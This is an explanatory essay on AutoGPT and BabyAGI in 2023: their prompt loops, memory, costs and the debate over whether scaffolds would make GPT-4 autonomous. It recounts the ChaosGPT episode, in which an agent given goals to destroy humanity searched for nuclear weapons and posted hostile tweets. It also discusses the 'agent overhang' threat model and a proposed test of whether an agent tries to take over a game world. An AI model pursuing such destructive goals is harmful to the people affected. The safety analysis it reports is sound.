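# AutoGPT and the 2023 expectation that scaffolds would make GPT-4 an autonomous agent

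## What was AutoGPT, and how did its loop work?

AutoGPT is an open-source program that the developer Toran Bruce Richards released on 30 March 2023. It took a user's goal, typed in plain English, and asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for the next step towards it. The program carried out that step, such as searching the web or writing a file, then gave the model the result and asked for another step. Three days later, the investor Yohei Nakajima published BabyAGI, a much smaller program based on a similar idea. Neither man had trained a model or altered GPT-4. Even so, many people who watched the demonstrations in April 2023 expected that such programs, with a little more work, would soon enable GPT-4 to finish long tasks alone. That did not happen with GPT-4, although similar loops did begin to work with later models.

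### GPT-4 and the basic terms

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. A language model takes in text and produces a likely continuation, and OpenAI had trained GPT-4 further so that the continuation would usually be a helpful answer to a question or an instruction. Most people used the model through ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat service, where a person reads each answer and decides what to type next. Programmers could also use it through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. In a single API call, a program sends GPT-4 a text, called the prompt, and receives one reply. The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so each new prompt has to include whatever the model needs from earlier steps of a task, and much of the machinery in AutoGPT exists for this reason.

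Models read and write text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word, and OpenAI bills by the token. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can process in one call, including both the prompt and the reply. The standard version of GPT-4 had a window of 8,192 tokens, or about 6,000 words. GPT-3.5, the older and cheaper model, had half that.

The scaffold is the ordinary program around the model that builds the prompts, runs the actions the model specifies and feeds the results back. Many later writers call it a "harness". An agent is the model and its scaffold working together towards a goal over many steps, with little or no human input between them. The loop is the cycle that an agent repeats, from the model's output to the action to the next prompt. Elicitation means getting more performance out of a model without changing its weights, the numbers set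 during training. AutoGPT was an example of elicitation, since Richards left GPT-4's weights unchanged and tried to make it autonomous with prompts and tools.

### Release and spread

Both programs came from people outside the large AI laboratories, according to Kahn (2023) in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* Richards had founded Significant Gravitas, an Edinburgh company that aimed to apply video game software techniques in other fields. Nakajima worked in Seattle as a partner at Untapped Capital, a small venture capital firm.

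Accounts differ slightly on when AutoGPT began. The *Auto-GPT* entry in Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet culture, dates a first version to 16 March, under a name close to "Entrepreneur-GPT". Richards posted a video demonstration on Twitter on 30 March, which most accounts give as the release date. The older name fits the original purpose. In an early version of the *Auto-GPT* README, the project's introductory page, the program "autonomously develops and manages businesses to increase net worth". A somewhat later version dropped the businesses and described a program that would pursue whatever goal the user set.

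BabyAGI had a similar start. Nakajima told Kahn that he had noticed people using ChatGPT as a "co-founder" for new companies, a trend called HustleGPT, and wondered whether GPT-4 could run the whole company by itself. He wrote a prototype and tweeted about it, and a friend named it. He realized only afterward that it would be more useful as a general tool for working through tasks than as an automatic founder. He described himself as an investor first and a newcomer to GitHub, the website where programmers share code, and he was surprised by how many developers began to run his program.

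AutoGPT became popular very quickly. On 2 April Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher and a co-founder of OpenAI, tweeted that "AutoGPTs" were the next frontier of prompt engineering, and Know Your Meme credits that tweet with the first surge of interest. A day later AutoGPT was the top trending project on GitHub, and by 12 April it had over 33,000 stars, which GitHub users give to mark a project. *Agents on the Brain*, an essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, reported that AutoGPT passed 100,000 stars on 21 April. That put it ahead of Go, Kubernetes and Node.js, which are widely used in professional software and had been collecting stars for years. BabyAGI had about 12,000. Starring a project takes one click and doesn't require installing it, so the count measures attention and is almost no evidence of how many people ran AutoGPT or whether it was useful to them. The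 Sequoia essay called the usefulness of these agents for real tasks unclear.

The most notorious AutoGPT agent was ChaosGPT. In early April an anonymous user gave AutoGPT five goals: to wipe out the human race, rule the world, spread chaos, control people by manipulating them, and live forever. According to press reports, the agent looked up nuclear weapons on the web and posted contemptuous tweets about human beings. Web search and tweeting were both ordinary AutoGPT commands, and nothing else of consequence happened. The episode still got AutoGPT into newspapers that had no other reason to write about it. It also showed that the scaffold would accept any goal, because AutoGPT pasted the user's text into the prompt and any refusal had to come from the model. Models did sometimes refuse. Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, an essay from a newsletter for AI engineers, mentions a BabyAGI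 run in which the agent refused an instruction to turn the world into paperclips. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, commented on the refusal with approval.

### One cycle, step by step

Other developers copied AutoGPT's code into their own accounts in spring 2023, and these copies show how it worked before later rewrites. Contributors changed details almost daily, so two copies are rarely identical, but the main design stayed the same through April.

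When first started, AutoGPT asked the user for the agent's name, a one-sentence role and up to five goals. It saved the answers in a file and offered to reuse them at the next start. By the summer, in the version that *Decoding Auto-GPT* walks through, the user typed a single request, such as a recipe for vegan chocolate, and GPT-4 wrote the name ("RecipeGPT"), the role and the five goals.

The scaffold used these answers to build a fixed text, the system prompt, which it placed at the start of every later call. A developer with the username stevenic spent a night feeding one such prompt to GPT-4 by hand, then published it in full on OpenAI's forum in *Dissecting Auto-GPT's prompt*. It opens with the agent's name and role and an order to make decisions without seeking the user's help. The goals come next, followed by constraints, including a stated 4,000-word limit on the model's short-term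 memory and an instruction to save important information to files immediately because of that limit.

The list of commands came next, with each command's name and arguments. Of the twenty in the specimen, one searched the web and another read a web page to answer a particular question. Six copied code repositories and wrote, read, extended, deleted or searched for files. Four dealt with program code, and four more started, messaged, listed and deleted helper agents, which were separate conversations with GPT-3.5 for simple subtasks. The remaining four generated an image, sent a tweet, did nothing, or declared the task complete and shut the program down. The list also included running arbitrary commands on the user's computer if the user had allowed this in the settings.

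After the commands, the prompt listed the agent's resources, such as internet access and long-term memory, and gave four instructions on "performance evaluation". These asked the model to review its actions continuously, criticise its own behaviour, learn from past decisions and finish in as few steps as possible because every command has a cost. *AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023), a copy from 19 April, contains the same four instructions verbatim. It is unclear whether they had much effect. *technical dive into autogpt*, an explainer by a developer who had run the program with both models, suggests they may lay the groundwork for self-improvement but does not settle whether they worked.

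The last part of the system prompt required GPT-4 to reply in JSON, a simple notation that labels every piece of text so that any program can read it. The whole scheme depended on this format, because an ordinary program cannot act on the prose GPT-4 normally produces. The reply had to have two parts. Under "thoughts", the model was to write its current thought, the reasoning behind it, a plan as a short bulleted list, constructive self-criticism and a sentence to say aloud to the user. Under "command", it was to name exactly one command, with arguments.

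When the reply arrived, the scaffold tried to parse it into its labelled pieces. Models sometimes left out a bracket or added a remark outside the braces, so the code had a series of fixes. It stripped out stray characters and tried again, then ran a routine that corrected common errors, then removed everything outside the first and last brace. If all of that failed, it sent the broken text to a GPT model with a description of the correct format and asked for a repaired version.

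Only the command had any direct effect on the world. The scaffold displayed the thoughts and included them in later prompts as part of the record, but it did not check whether the command agreed with the plan or whether the model had followed its own criticism. The thoughts could still matter indirectly, because a model tends to choose better after writing out its reasoning. In his trials, stevenic ran into problems when he removed the reasoning field, but he was not convinced that the criticism field was needed. This is weak evidence because it comes from one person experimenting for one night, though nobody else seems to have tested the fields separately that spring.

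The scaffold normally showed the user each proposed command and waited for approval before executing it. In the early version the user typed "NEXT COMMAND" to approve it. Later the letter "y" was enough, and "y -5" approved five commands in a row. The user could also type a comment, in which case the command did not run and the model received the comment in place of a result. This arrangement was somewhat odd, because the prompt told the model to expect no user assistance while a person was approving its commands.

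After approval, the scaffold matched the command's name to a piece of its own code, ran that code with the arguments, and wrote a sentence naming the command and its result. If the command failed, for example because a file did not exist, the error message became the result, and the model could read it and try something else.

### How AutoGPT remembered

The model retained nothing, so the scaffold kept two records of the run, a message history and a vector memory. The message history listed, in order, everything that had passed between the scaffold and the model. For the vector memory, the scaffold joined the model's reply, the result and the user's input into one passage after each step and sent it to an OpenAI service that converts text into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, so a program can find related texts by looking for the closest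 lists. AutoGPT at first stored the embeddings in Pinecone, a commercial database service. Later, users could instead choose a local file or one of two open-source databases, Redis and Milvus.

The file *AutoGPT / autogpt /chat.py* contains the procedure that built the next prompt from both records. It took the last nine messages and looked up the ten stored passages closest to them. It placed these passages after the system prompt and the current time, under a line that introduced them as events from the model's past. If the text so far exceeded 2,500 tokens, it dropped retrieved passages one at a time until the total fitted. It then added messages from the history, newest first, until it reached one that was too long for the remaining space, keeping 1,000 tokens free for the reply. The prompt ended with a fixed sentence that asked the model to determine the next command and answer in the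 required format. The programmers explained in a comment that this sentence came last because the material in the middle could distract the model and make it forget that its job was to choose the next step.

This procedure left little room for recent history. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, about what GPT-3.5 could handle, the reply took 1,000 and the system prompt and memories took up to 2,500. That left as little as 500 tokens, or fewer than 400 words. One long search result could fill that space. If the result didn't fit, the procedure left it out, along with everything older. With GPT-4 and a limit of 8,000 tokens, at least 4,500 remained, which is still only a few pages.

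Some of this space was wasted because, as stevenic pointed out, every model reply went into both records and could appear twice in one prompt. He also saw no need for the vector memory in the one task he had followed through, and suggested keeping the history in order instead. Latent Space similarly asked why everyone was using Pinecone to store about ten items. Pinecone is a database that can search millions of passages, far more than a run of thirty steps needed. It made more sense for the runs people hoped for, which would last days and produce far more text than any context window could hold.

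Users' reports about AutoGPT from April 2023, good or bad, do not necessarily describe GPT-4. The main loop called whichever model the settings listed as the "fast" one, and a programmer acknowledged in a note beside the call that this hard-coded GPT-3.5. Users who installed such a version and left the settings alone were watching GPT-3.5 choose the commands, although the project's stated aim was to make GPT-4 autonomous. Users could change the setting, but many did not yet have access to GPT-4, because OpenAI was admitting programmers to its API gradually, and AutoGPT offered a mode for those without it. Comparisons from the time favour GPT-4, and *technical dive into autogpt* found its output definitely better in this loop.

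### An invented example

Suppose that a user creates an agent with the name MuseumGPT and the role of planning days out. It has two goals: to find the opening hours of the town's three museums, and to save them in a file with the name hours.txt. The first prompt contains the system prompt, the date and the closing request for a command. There are no memories yet. GPT-4 might answer like this:

```
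{
  "thoughts": {
    "text": "I need a list of the museums in the town.",
    "reasoning": "I cannot look up hours before I know the names.",
    "plan": "- search for the museums\n- read each website\n- save the hours",
    "criticism": "I should save each result as soon as I have it.",
    "speak": "I will start by searching for the museums."
  },
  "command": {
    "name": "google",
    "args": {"input": "museums in town opening hours"}
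  }
}
```

The scaffold parses the reply, prints the thoughts and shows the user that the next action is a Google search. The user types "y". The search returns eight links, which the scaffold adds to the history as the result of the command. It also stores the reply and the links together as the first passage in the vector memory.

The second prompt repeats the system prompt word for word, then adds the stored passage, the first reply and the eight links. GPT-4 processes all of this from scratch. If things go well, it picks the most promising link and requests the command that reads a web page, with a question about opening hours. After two more pages, it should request the command that writes a file, and then the one that shuts the program down. Without errors, the whole task would take about eight cycles.

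The model makes all of those choices. The scaffold does not track the three museums, and it does not check whether the agent has visited the same website four times or written the file with one museum missing. It also does not check whether the goals have been met, so the run ends when the model reports that they have or when the user stops it.

In practice, the helper agents added steps. In the run that stevenic followed, the goal was a short story about flowers, and after one search GPT-4's next step was to start a helper to generate story ideas. The helper received only the prompt GPT-4 had written for it, not the search results. Later, GPT-4 wrote a small program to pick the best of eight ideas and issued the command "evaluate_code". In stevenic's view, this meant using a separate model call to guess the program's output when the model could simply have chosen an idea. He removed the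 helpers from his own version and reported that this roughly halved the number of model calls.

### Continuous mode

A user who did not want to approve each step could start AutoGPT in continuous mode. The scaffold then ran each command without asking, either indefinitely or for a number of cycles set by the user. AutoGPT was fully autonomous only in this mode, and its developers advised against using it. Their README called it potentially dangerous and warned that the agent might run forever or do things the user would not normally authorise. For work where a mistake could damage the user's computer, they also recommended a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer isolated from the real one.

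Latent Space thought the default mode already made things easier for users, because pressing a key to approve a step is easier than writing the next message. Its essay described continuous mode as "very likely to go wrong", so users still had to watch the agent closely, which saved them typing but not much time. The first formal tests of how far a GPT-4 agent could get unsupervised came later.

### BabyAGI and the task list

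BabyAGI took another approach to planning. Nakajima's first version had fewer than 150 lines of code, where AutoGPT by mid-April had about 7,300, and at its centre was an explicit list of tasks, which the scaffold kept. The user supplied an objective and a first task. After that the program went round a loop with a separate prompt for each of three jobs, and people usually called the three "agents", although each was just a call to a model with its own instructions:

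1. The execution agent took the first task on the list and carried it out, with relevant results of earlier tasks in its prompt. The scaffold stored the new result in a vector database.
2. The task creation agent read the objective, the new result and the tasks still open, and wrote further tasks.
3. The prioritisation agent put the whole list into a new order, and the loop began again with whatever task was now first.

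The loop ran until the list was empty. Latent Space counts a fourth agent, the "context agent", which retrieves earlier results from the database. *What is BabyAGI?*, an IBM explainer by Belcic and Stryker, describes the same loop of creating, executing and prioritising tasks around a vector store.

In AutoGPT, the plan was a short bulleted list in the model's reply, which GPT-4 rewrote at every step and could change or lose. In BabyAGI, the plan was a task list stored outside the model, and each task stayed in place until the scaffold removed it or a later call reordered the list. This made the plan more stable, but every task required three model calls, two of them only to manage the list. The creation agent could also keep adding tasks, so the list might never run out.

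The larger difference was that BabyAGI at first had no tools. Kahn noted that the original version did not act on its own answers and that other developers added that ability later. To "execute" a task, a model simply wrote text about it. Asked for the museums and their opening hours, the first BabyAGI would have produced a sensible list of subtasks and then filled in the hours from what the model had retained of its training data, whether or not they were correct. E2B's *A simple framework for managing tasks using AI*, a catalogue entry from a company that sells services for agents, also lists GPT-3.5 as the default model for these calls.

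Accounts from the time disagree on whether AutoGPT and BabyAGI used LangChain, a popular open-source toolkit for chaining prompts together, though their loops were simple enough to write without a toolkit. Kahn lists it among the parts of an AutoGPT, and Belcic and Stryker list it as part of BabyAGI. Latent Space says that neither program used it and that Nakajima had added it to BabyAGI and then removed it, which would explain the confusion, at least about BabyAGI.

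### The older pattern: ReAct

Little in either program was new. The basic cycle comes from ReAct ("reasoning and acting"), a method Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022. In ReAct, a model writes a thought about the problem, then names an action from a given set of tools. The surrounding program runs the action and adds the result to the text as an observation, and the model continues with its next thought. *Decoding Auto-GPT* identifies AutoGPT's reply format as an extension of this pattern: the thoughts and the command correspond to ReAct's thought and action, the command's result is the observation, and Richards added the plan and the self-criticism.

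Language models had also used tools before AutoGPT. Latent Space traces this back to 2021, when Sharif Shameem demonstrated GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, steering a web browser to buy a pair of headphones. OpenAI's WebGPT had searched the web and answered questions with references, and the programmer Nat Friedman's NatBot had used a model to make a restaurant reservation from a one-sentence instruction. Vector databases were already commonly used to show a model passages from documents too long for its context window.

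AutoGPT put these parts into one free program that a hobbyist could install in an afternoon. It also let the loop run towards an open-ended goal, whereas earlier systems had mostly handled a single question or errand. The Latent Space essay counted planning and ranking tasks as a new capability too. But it also cited a Microsoft paper that found planning to be a notable weakness of GPT-4, and it concluded that reliable planning would probably need better models. GPT-4 was also new, and had been out for two weeks when Richards posted his demonstration. Much of the excitement came from the idea that an old pattern might behave quite differently with a much stronger model.

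### What a run cost

Every cycle required at least one paid call. At launch, the standard version of GPT-4 cost $0.03 per thousand prompt tokens and $0.06 per thousand reply tokens. A typical step in the middle of a run, with a 6,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply, therefore cost $0.18 for the prompt and $0.03 for the reply, or $0.21 in total. Fifty such steps cost $10.50.

Most of that money pays for input. Over the fifty steps, the model generates 25,000 tokens but processes 300,000 tokens of input, because the scaffold resends the system prompt, the memories and the recent history with every call. A person who asks ChatGPT the same questions and remembers the answers doesn't need to repeat the instructions each time. Once the prompt reached its length limit, the scaffold dropped older material, so the input for the hundredth step cost about as much as the input for the fiftieth. Calls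 to helper agents and repairs of broken JSON added to the cost, mostly at the much lower rates for GPT-3.5.

These figures agree with what the developers reported. In the README they asked for donations because a full day of development could easily cost $20 in API charges, which pays for about 95 steps at $0.21 each. That is cheap compared with a day of skilled work if the steps achieve something, but it is expensive for a hobby, especially when the agent goes astray, because useless steps cost as much as useful ones. At two steps a minute, an agent left in continuous mode for eight hours would cost about $200. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist whom Kahn interviewed, considered accidental charges of this kind the most immediate risk of the new programs. AutoGPT's developers urged users to set a spending limit with OpenAI before starting.

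## Why did people expect a loop to make GPT-4 autonomous, and who doubted it?

Hardly anyone who was excited about AutoGPT in April 2023 claimed that it already worked well. In *On AutoGPT*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, asked what the program had accomplished so far and answered "absolutely nothing". He then acknowledged that some people found it useful for market research, but most of the successes he could find were things that GPT-4 or Microsoft's Bing chatbot could do without a loop. AutoGPT lost focus, repeated itself and left work half finished. Mowshowitz still thought that agents of this kind would matter a great deal. People were excited about what would happen once thousands of programmers had improved the loop, and the doubters mostly disputed the reasons for expecting that improvement to go far.

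### Earlier gains from prompts alone

Programmers already had good evidence that changing the prompt could greatly improve a model's performance without changing its weights. The best-known case is chain-of-thought prompting, which Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google tested in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). They gave models mathematical word problems with a few solved examples in the prompt. The ordinary examples gave only a question and its answer, while the new ones also showed the intermediate steps. When a problem described a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more, the model answered 27 after the ordinary examples. After the worked examples, it wrote that 23 minus 20 is 3 and that 3 plus 6 is 9. On GSM8K, a set of such problems, this change more than doubled the scores of the largest models, and Google's PaLM scored higher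 than a version of GPT-3 specially trained for the task.

The researchers also tested whether the model did better simply because it produced more text. It did only about as well as with ordinary prompting when it printed a row of dots before answering, or when it gave its reasoning after the answer. The gain came from writing out the steps in words before the answer. AutoGPT's reply format does the same, putting the model's thoughts before the command.

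*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), which appeared in March, was closer to AutoGPT because its method was already a loop. An agent attempts a task and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt fails, a model writes a short note on what went wrong, and the note goes into the prompt for the next attempt. The revised version of the paper reports 91% on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, where the best earlier result was GPT-4's 80%. In AlfWorld, a simulated household with tasks such as finding a spatula or chilling a tomato, an agent running on GPT-3 completed 130 of 134 tasks, a gain of 22 percentage points over ReAct alone. On HotPotQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the gain was 20 points.

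People who expected a loop to help GPT-4 had two published precedents with large effects. But both involved short tasks, and the experiments supplied help that AutoGPT didn't have. On HotPotQA, the program compared each answer with the correct one and let the agent retry its failures. In AlfWorld, the environment signalled when a task was complete, and the program reset the household before each new attempt. An AutoGPT user who asked for a profitable business had no answer key and could not restore the starting conditions after a bad decision. GPT-4 had to judge its own success, and Shinn and colleagues list reliance on the model's self-evaluation as a disadvantage of their method.

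Wei and colleagues also found that chain-of-thought prompting helped only models with around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored worse than when they answered directly. Even large models gained little or nothing on problems that needed a single step. The prompt seems to have drawn out an ability that the largest models already had. In April 2023 nobody knew whether GPT-4 had a similar hidden ability to manage a project for a day.

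### Adding what GPT-4 lacked

Seth Herd, a researcher with a background in cognitive neuroscience, argued in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* that the loop gave GPT-4 several faculties that are central to human intelligence and that the bare model lacked. These included executive function (breaking a goal into parts and deciding which comes next), reflective thought, and episodic memory (memory of particular events, such as what one has already tried). He predicted that these additions would very likely raise the model's effective intelligence greatly in the near future, but conceded that the existing programs were limited and error-prone.

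The names of these faculties describe what the parts of the scaffold were for, but the parts were crude. AutoGPT's episodic memory was a similarity search, and its reflection was a line of unchecked self-criticism. GPT-4 still made every executive decision. A scaffold could fix its failures at long tasks if they happened because it had nowhere to keep a plan or a record, but if it chose badly or couldn't tell good work from bad, the loop would only give it more chances to make those mistakes. Herd later moved partly towards the second explanation. In a review under his post, he wrote that step-by-step thinking had worked less well by default than he had expected, because people seldom write down all their reasoning and models therefore have few examples to learn from. It took specialized training to improve it.

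*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, by Microsoft researchers, reported that GPT-4 was weak at planning, which could support either side. An optimist could take it as a reason to build a loop, since a model that plans badly within one answer might do better over many calls, with a chance to revise. A doubter could reply that the same model would produce both the plan and the revisions. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *On AutoGPT* concluded that creating an agent was already a solved problem, except for the lack of a robust way to generate plans that were even vaguely possible.

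### A few days' work

People were almost as impressed by how quickly the programs appeared as by the programs themselves. Herd had expected somebody to try self-prompting, but not that it would be so easy. He estimated that the first implementation took about three days, and noted that GPT-4 had written BabyAGI's code. Connecting a model to other software was also easy, since GPT-4 could learn to use new tools from about forty examples. Herd reasoned that if the first version took only days, improvements might also come more easily than anyone had guessed. Mowshowitz thought one known fault, getting caught in a loop, was easy to fix, and pointed out that nobody had yet tried the obvious remedies for another, distraction.

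However, the first version was quick to write because GPT-4 did the difficult part. BabyAGI's code was short because it left every decision to the model. A programmer could fix some of the remaining faults with a rule, but only better judgement could fix others. Repetition could be either kind. In its AlfWorld experiments, *Reflexion* ended an attempt if the agent had repeated the same action and got the same response for more than three cycles. That rule would not catch an agent that researches one question three times in different words. Detecting that kind of repetition requires understanding what the agent is doing, which again depends on the model.

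Mowshowitz expected that as people improved the scaffolds, they would learn which problems were hard for the model itself and which only needed better code around it. This was sensible, but it isn't evidence that most of the problems only needed better code.

### Building large tasks out of small ones

Mowshowitz also argued that progress might accelerate, and thought it reasonable to expect several large jumps in ability as agents got better at subtasks. He compared these subtasks to recursive function calls. A function is a named piece of code that does one job, and once it works, programmers can use it inside larger functions without thinking about its contents. An agent would likewise split a task into subtasks, and split those again, until each piece was small enough for the model to do directly. Once the agent could reliably complete pieces of a certain size, it could treat each one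 as a single step in something larger. For example, an agent that can always find a museum's opening hours can use that as one step in planning a day out, and planning a day as one step in planning a holiday.

The argument depends heavily on the word "reliably". Suppose that a task has ten subtasks, that all ten must succeed, and that failures are independent of one another. If the agent completes each subtask 95% of the time, it completes the whole task with probability

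0.95^10 ≈ 0.60.

If a project consists of ten such tasks, the probability that all 100 subtasks succeed is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. To finish one ten-part task 95% of the time, the agent would have to complete each subtask about 99.5% of the time, and to finish the whole project that often, about 99.95%. Each new level of the hierarchy cuts the tolerable failure rate for each subtask to roughly a tenth.

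These figures are too pessimistic if the agent can notice a failure and try again. If it retries each failed subtask once, with the same 95% chance of success, the success rate per subtask rises to 99.75%, and the ten-part task succeeds about 97.5% of the time. Mowshowitz mentioned a condition related to noticing failures when he wrote that recursion would work especially well if the system had a good grasp of which subtasks it could and couldn't assign successfully.

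### A computer that runs on text

Andrej Karpathy's tweet of 2 April compared one call to GPT with one instruction on a computer. Programmers could string such calls together into programs, with the prompt defining the tools and the loop moving data in and out of the context window. Nine days later a blog post developed the same comparison at length. Beren (2023), in *Scaffolded LLMs natural language computers*, matched the parts of an agent to those of an ordinary computer:

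| Ordinary computer | Agent built on a language model |
|---|---|
| Processor | The model |
| Working memory (RAM) | The prompt, up to the limit of the context window |
| Disk | The vector memory |
| Controller that fetches data from the disk | The rule for choosing which stored passages to retrieve |
| Drivers for screens, printers and other devices | Plugins and similar tools |
| Program | The scaffold |

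Beren estimated GPT-4's memory and speed as if it were a computer. Its context window of about 8,000 tokens made its memory roughly comparable to that of the Commodore 64, a home computer of the early 1980s. If one operation means generating about 100 tokens, GPT-4 performed about one operation per second and GPT-3.5 about ten. An ordinary processor performs billions per second, though each is far simpler.

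People who accepted the comparison had reason to expect a lot from scaffolds. Chain-of-thought prompting and reflection would be like the basic instructions of an early machine, with decades of programming languages and software still to come. Beren also expected scaffolds to improve faster than the models. Only a few companies can afford to train a large model, and a mistake in training can set them back months, but almost anybody can write a scaffold and change it the same afternoon.

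The idea had some mathematical support. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2023) describes a stored-instruction computer programmed with a specific set of prompts. "Universal" means that the model and memory together can carry out any computation, given enough memory and time. This guarantees little in practice, because very simple machines are also universal, and most of them would be impractical for tasks such as running a business.

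Beren explained where the comparison fails. Programmers can build layers of software on top of one another because a processor almost never gets an operation wrong and each operation has exactly one correct result. A model's operations have neither property. If a scaffold asks for a summary of a long text, many summaries would be acceptable, there is no agreed best one, and the quality varies from one call to the next. Beren concluded that individual operations must become much more reliable before anyone can build powerful abstractions on them, or else that agents will need an equivalent of the error-correcting codes that repair flipped bits in hardware. But a computer can detect a flipped bit with simple arithmetic, and no comparable check exists for a summary that omits a fact needed later. Beren had opened the post by suggesting that GPT-4 might have become reliable enough to make agents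 viable, so the post contains both the optimistic case and one of the best reasons to doubt it.

### What surprised the first users

Some people who installed the programs soon had more practical doubts. One of them replied to Herd's post after several days with both AutoGPT and BabyAGI, surprised at how hard it was to get useful planning out of them. The programs drifted off course even on tasks that seemed well suited to a language model, such as writing blog posts from a list or book chapters from an outline. GPT-4 had seemed much more coherent in ordinary chats. The user thought this was because a person in a chat keeps giving hints, corrects misunderstandings and asks for another answer when the first is poor, and added that it is easy to underestimate how much this helps.

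This is a good explanation, and it somewhat weakens every argument for the loop. People had formed their opinion of GPT-4 in ChatGPT, where they were part of the system, and then asked how it would perform without them. But the reports are anecdotes, and some of those users were probably running GPT-3.5. Another commenter, who had watched AutoGPT for hours as entertainment and enjoyed seeing it go off track, thought its prompts were obviously badly structured and warned against generalising from it.

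### "A minimal wrapper or not at all"

One reader of Herd's post found AutoGPT's failure reassuring. The reader argued that if GPT-4 had the raw ability to understand its situation and pursue a goal, even a crude self-prompting loop should bring it out, because a capable model would recognise what the loop offered and use it well. Any model that was not catastrophically dangerous on release or with a minimal wrapper would therefore not be dangerous at all. If the first simple attempts to make a new model into an agent failed, people could probably relax about that model. If larger and larger models kept failing in the same way, this would be evidence that the whole approach was safe.

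The reader also theorized that this happened because the text AutoGPT displayed as thoughts was a poor substitute for whatever thinking GPT-4 does inside the network as it computes each token. On this view, better wrappers could rearrange the text but not change that inner process.

Chain-of-thought prompting is an awkward case for this argument because a small change to the prompt had a large effect on the same model. The reader saw the problem and joked about having to admit being wrong if somebody added a similarly simple trick to AutoGPT and it took off. But such a trick can also count as part of a minimal wrapper, and Wei and colleagues found that only the largest models benefit, which fits the idea that the ability has to be in the model first. The argument's weakness is that it sets no limit on how much engineering a "minimal" wrapper may contain. It is also an argument about catastrophe,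 and a better scaffold might make GPT-4 considerably more useful for office work while leaving it nowhere near able to threaten anyone.

Other readers thought that details of the scaffold could be decisive, because GPT-4 cannot learn from experience beyond what fits in its context window and the scaffold has to compensate. A commenter who had spent a long time running Dungeons & Dragons games in ChatGPT found that, in a plain chat, the model eventually forgot the earlier story. Asking for a summary and starting again from it worked much better, and having a second model continually prune the record was smoother still. The commenter suspected that the passages AutoGPT retrieved might be worse than no memory at all, because the wrong ones could overwhelm the original instructions.

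### Causes and goals

Sarah Constantin, a science and technology writer, doubted that language models were on course to become real agents. In *Why I Am Not An AI Doomer*, published in April 2023, she agreed that a sufficiently powerful AI system with goals would threaten humanity's existence. But she did not think existing models, with or without a loop, were close to that, because they lacked causal models and robust goals.

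An agent needs a causal model to predict the effects of its actions, including ones it has never taken. Such a model is hard to learn from observation alone. A reader defending her point gave the example of wind and swaying trees. Someone who could only watch the two occur together would have trouble deciding which causes the other, while someone who shakes a tree quickly learns that this produces no wind. Language models learn from text that people have written, so they are mostly limited to watching. AutoGPT let GPT-4 act and see the results, but the results went into the prompt and never changed the weights.

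Constantin called a goal robust if it survives a change in how the agent represents the world. A chess program trained on only one format for representing the game would generally fail with another, while a person who wants to win still wants to win when the pieces have an unfamiliar shape. AutoGPT repeated the same wording of a goal in every prompt, but GPT-4 had to interpret that wording again each time, in light of the latest web results. Herd was optimistic, but he also warned that an agent could misinterpret its starting goals or lose track of them among its subgoals.

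Mowshowitz praised the essay but disagreed with most of it. He could not see how a model could represent the world well without representing causes, so he expected causal understanding to emerge as models improved, without anyone adding it on purpose. He took the lack of robust goals more seriously and thought it might be AutoGPT's fatal weakness, but he believed that years of tinkering by the whole internet would solve it. Some readers argued that a model might have agency that appears only when a prompt calls for it. Another replied that giving a model a task that requires agency doesn't make it agentic, and that a model without agency will do the task badly. AutoGPT's failures were consistent with that reply, but they would look the same if the model had agency and the prompt was poor.

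Constantin also thought that the field's incentives favored steady, incremental work, so an advance towards true agency would have to come from a few mavericks working with little support. Mowshowitz was confident that she was wrong, since a working agent would be enormously profitable. She later came to agree with him, writing in *Rethinking AI* that she no longer stood by the 2023 essay as written, that she had seriously underrated the AI industry, and that it would probably create real minds sooner or later. She still thought that there was something special about goal-seeking, which she did not fully understand, and that no current model had it.

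She gave no test for the kind of agency she had in mind, so it is hard to say what result would have proved her wrong about AutoGPT. Her objection also doesn't rule out useful agents. She distinguished the attentive thinking people do when they face something new from the near-automatic thinking they rely on for much of the day. Mowshowitz inferred that an agent limited to the automatic kind could still carry out established routines on a computer, and that this could be worth a lot of money.

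### The agent overhang

Mowshowitz was glad that people were building agents in 2023, even though he feared what later ones might do. He worried about what he called an "agent overhang". If companies kept improving language models but everybody used them only to answer questions, the models' potential as agents would grow without anyone seeing it. Somebody could then attach a loop to a very strong model, and the world would have to deal with a highly capable agent with no experience of weaker ones.

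He would have preferred that nobody turn language models into agents, but he saw no chance of that, and ChaosGPT showed how quickly somebody would try the worst possible goal. He therefore thought it better to start with weak models, because agents would then improve gradually, early incidents would serve as warnings, and people would have several chances to correct their mistakes. He wanted researchers to measure at every stage how much damage an agent could do. He suggested, for example, giving an agent a goal in an online game, such as collecting as much gold as possible, and seeing whether it tried to take over the game world.

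Others thought scaffolds themselves had safety advantages. Herd called the new agents terrible news for the urgency of the problem, but pointed out that they took their goals and reasoned in English, so people could read what they were doing. According to *What is scaffolding*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, the company Conjecture pursued scaffolding as an alternative to larger models, partly because it considered scaffolding safer.

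The overhang argument works only if people respond to the alarms. One commenter on Herd's post feared that ChaosGPT would fail so badly that people would treat the idea of telling an AI to hurt people as a joke. Early agents might also attract money and talent that bring dangerous agents sooner, though this matters little to someone who, like Mowshowitz, regards agents as inevitable.

The more the scaffold matters, the larger an overhang can become. If a crude loop is enough to reveal what a model can do, hobbyists will attach one within days of every release, and the model's potential will not stay hidden for long. A new model could still bring a sudden jump, which practice with older agents would not prevent. If a model needs years of scaffold engineering to show its full ability as an agent, much more hidden ability can accumulate, and early practice is more useful. In that case, AutoGPT's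 enthusiasts were also right to expect so much from improving the loop around GPT-4.

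## How did GPT-4 agents do when they were tested?

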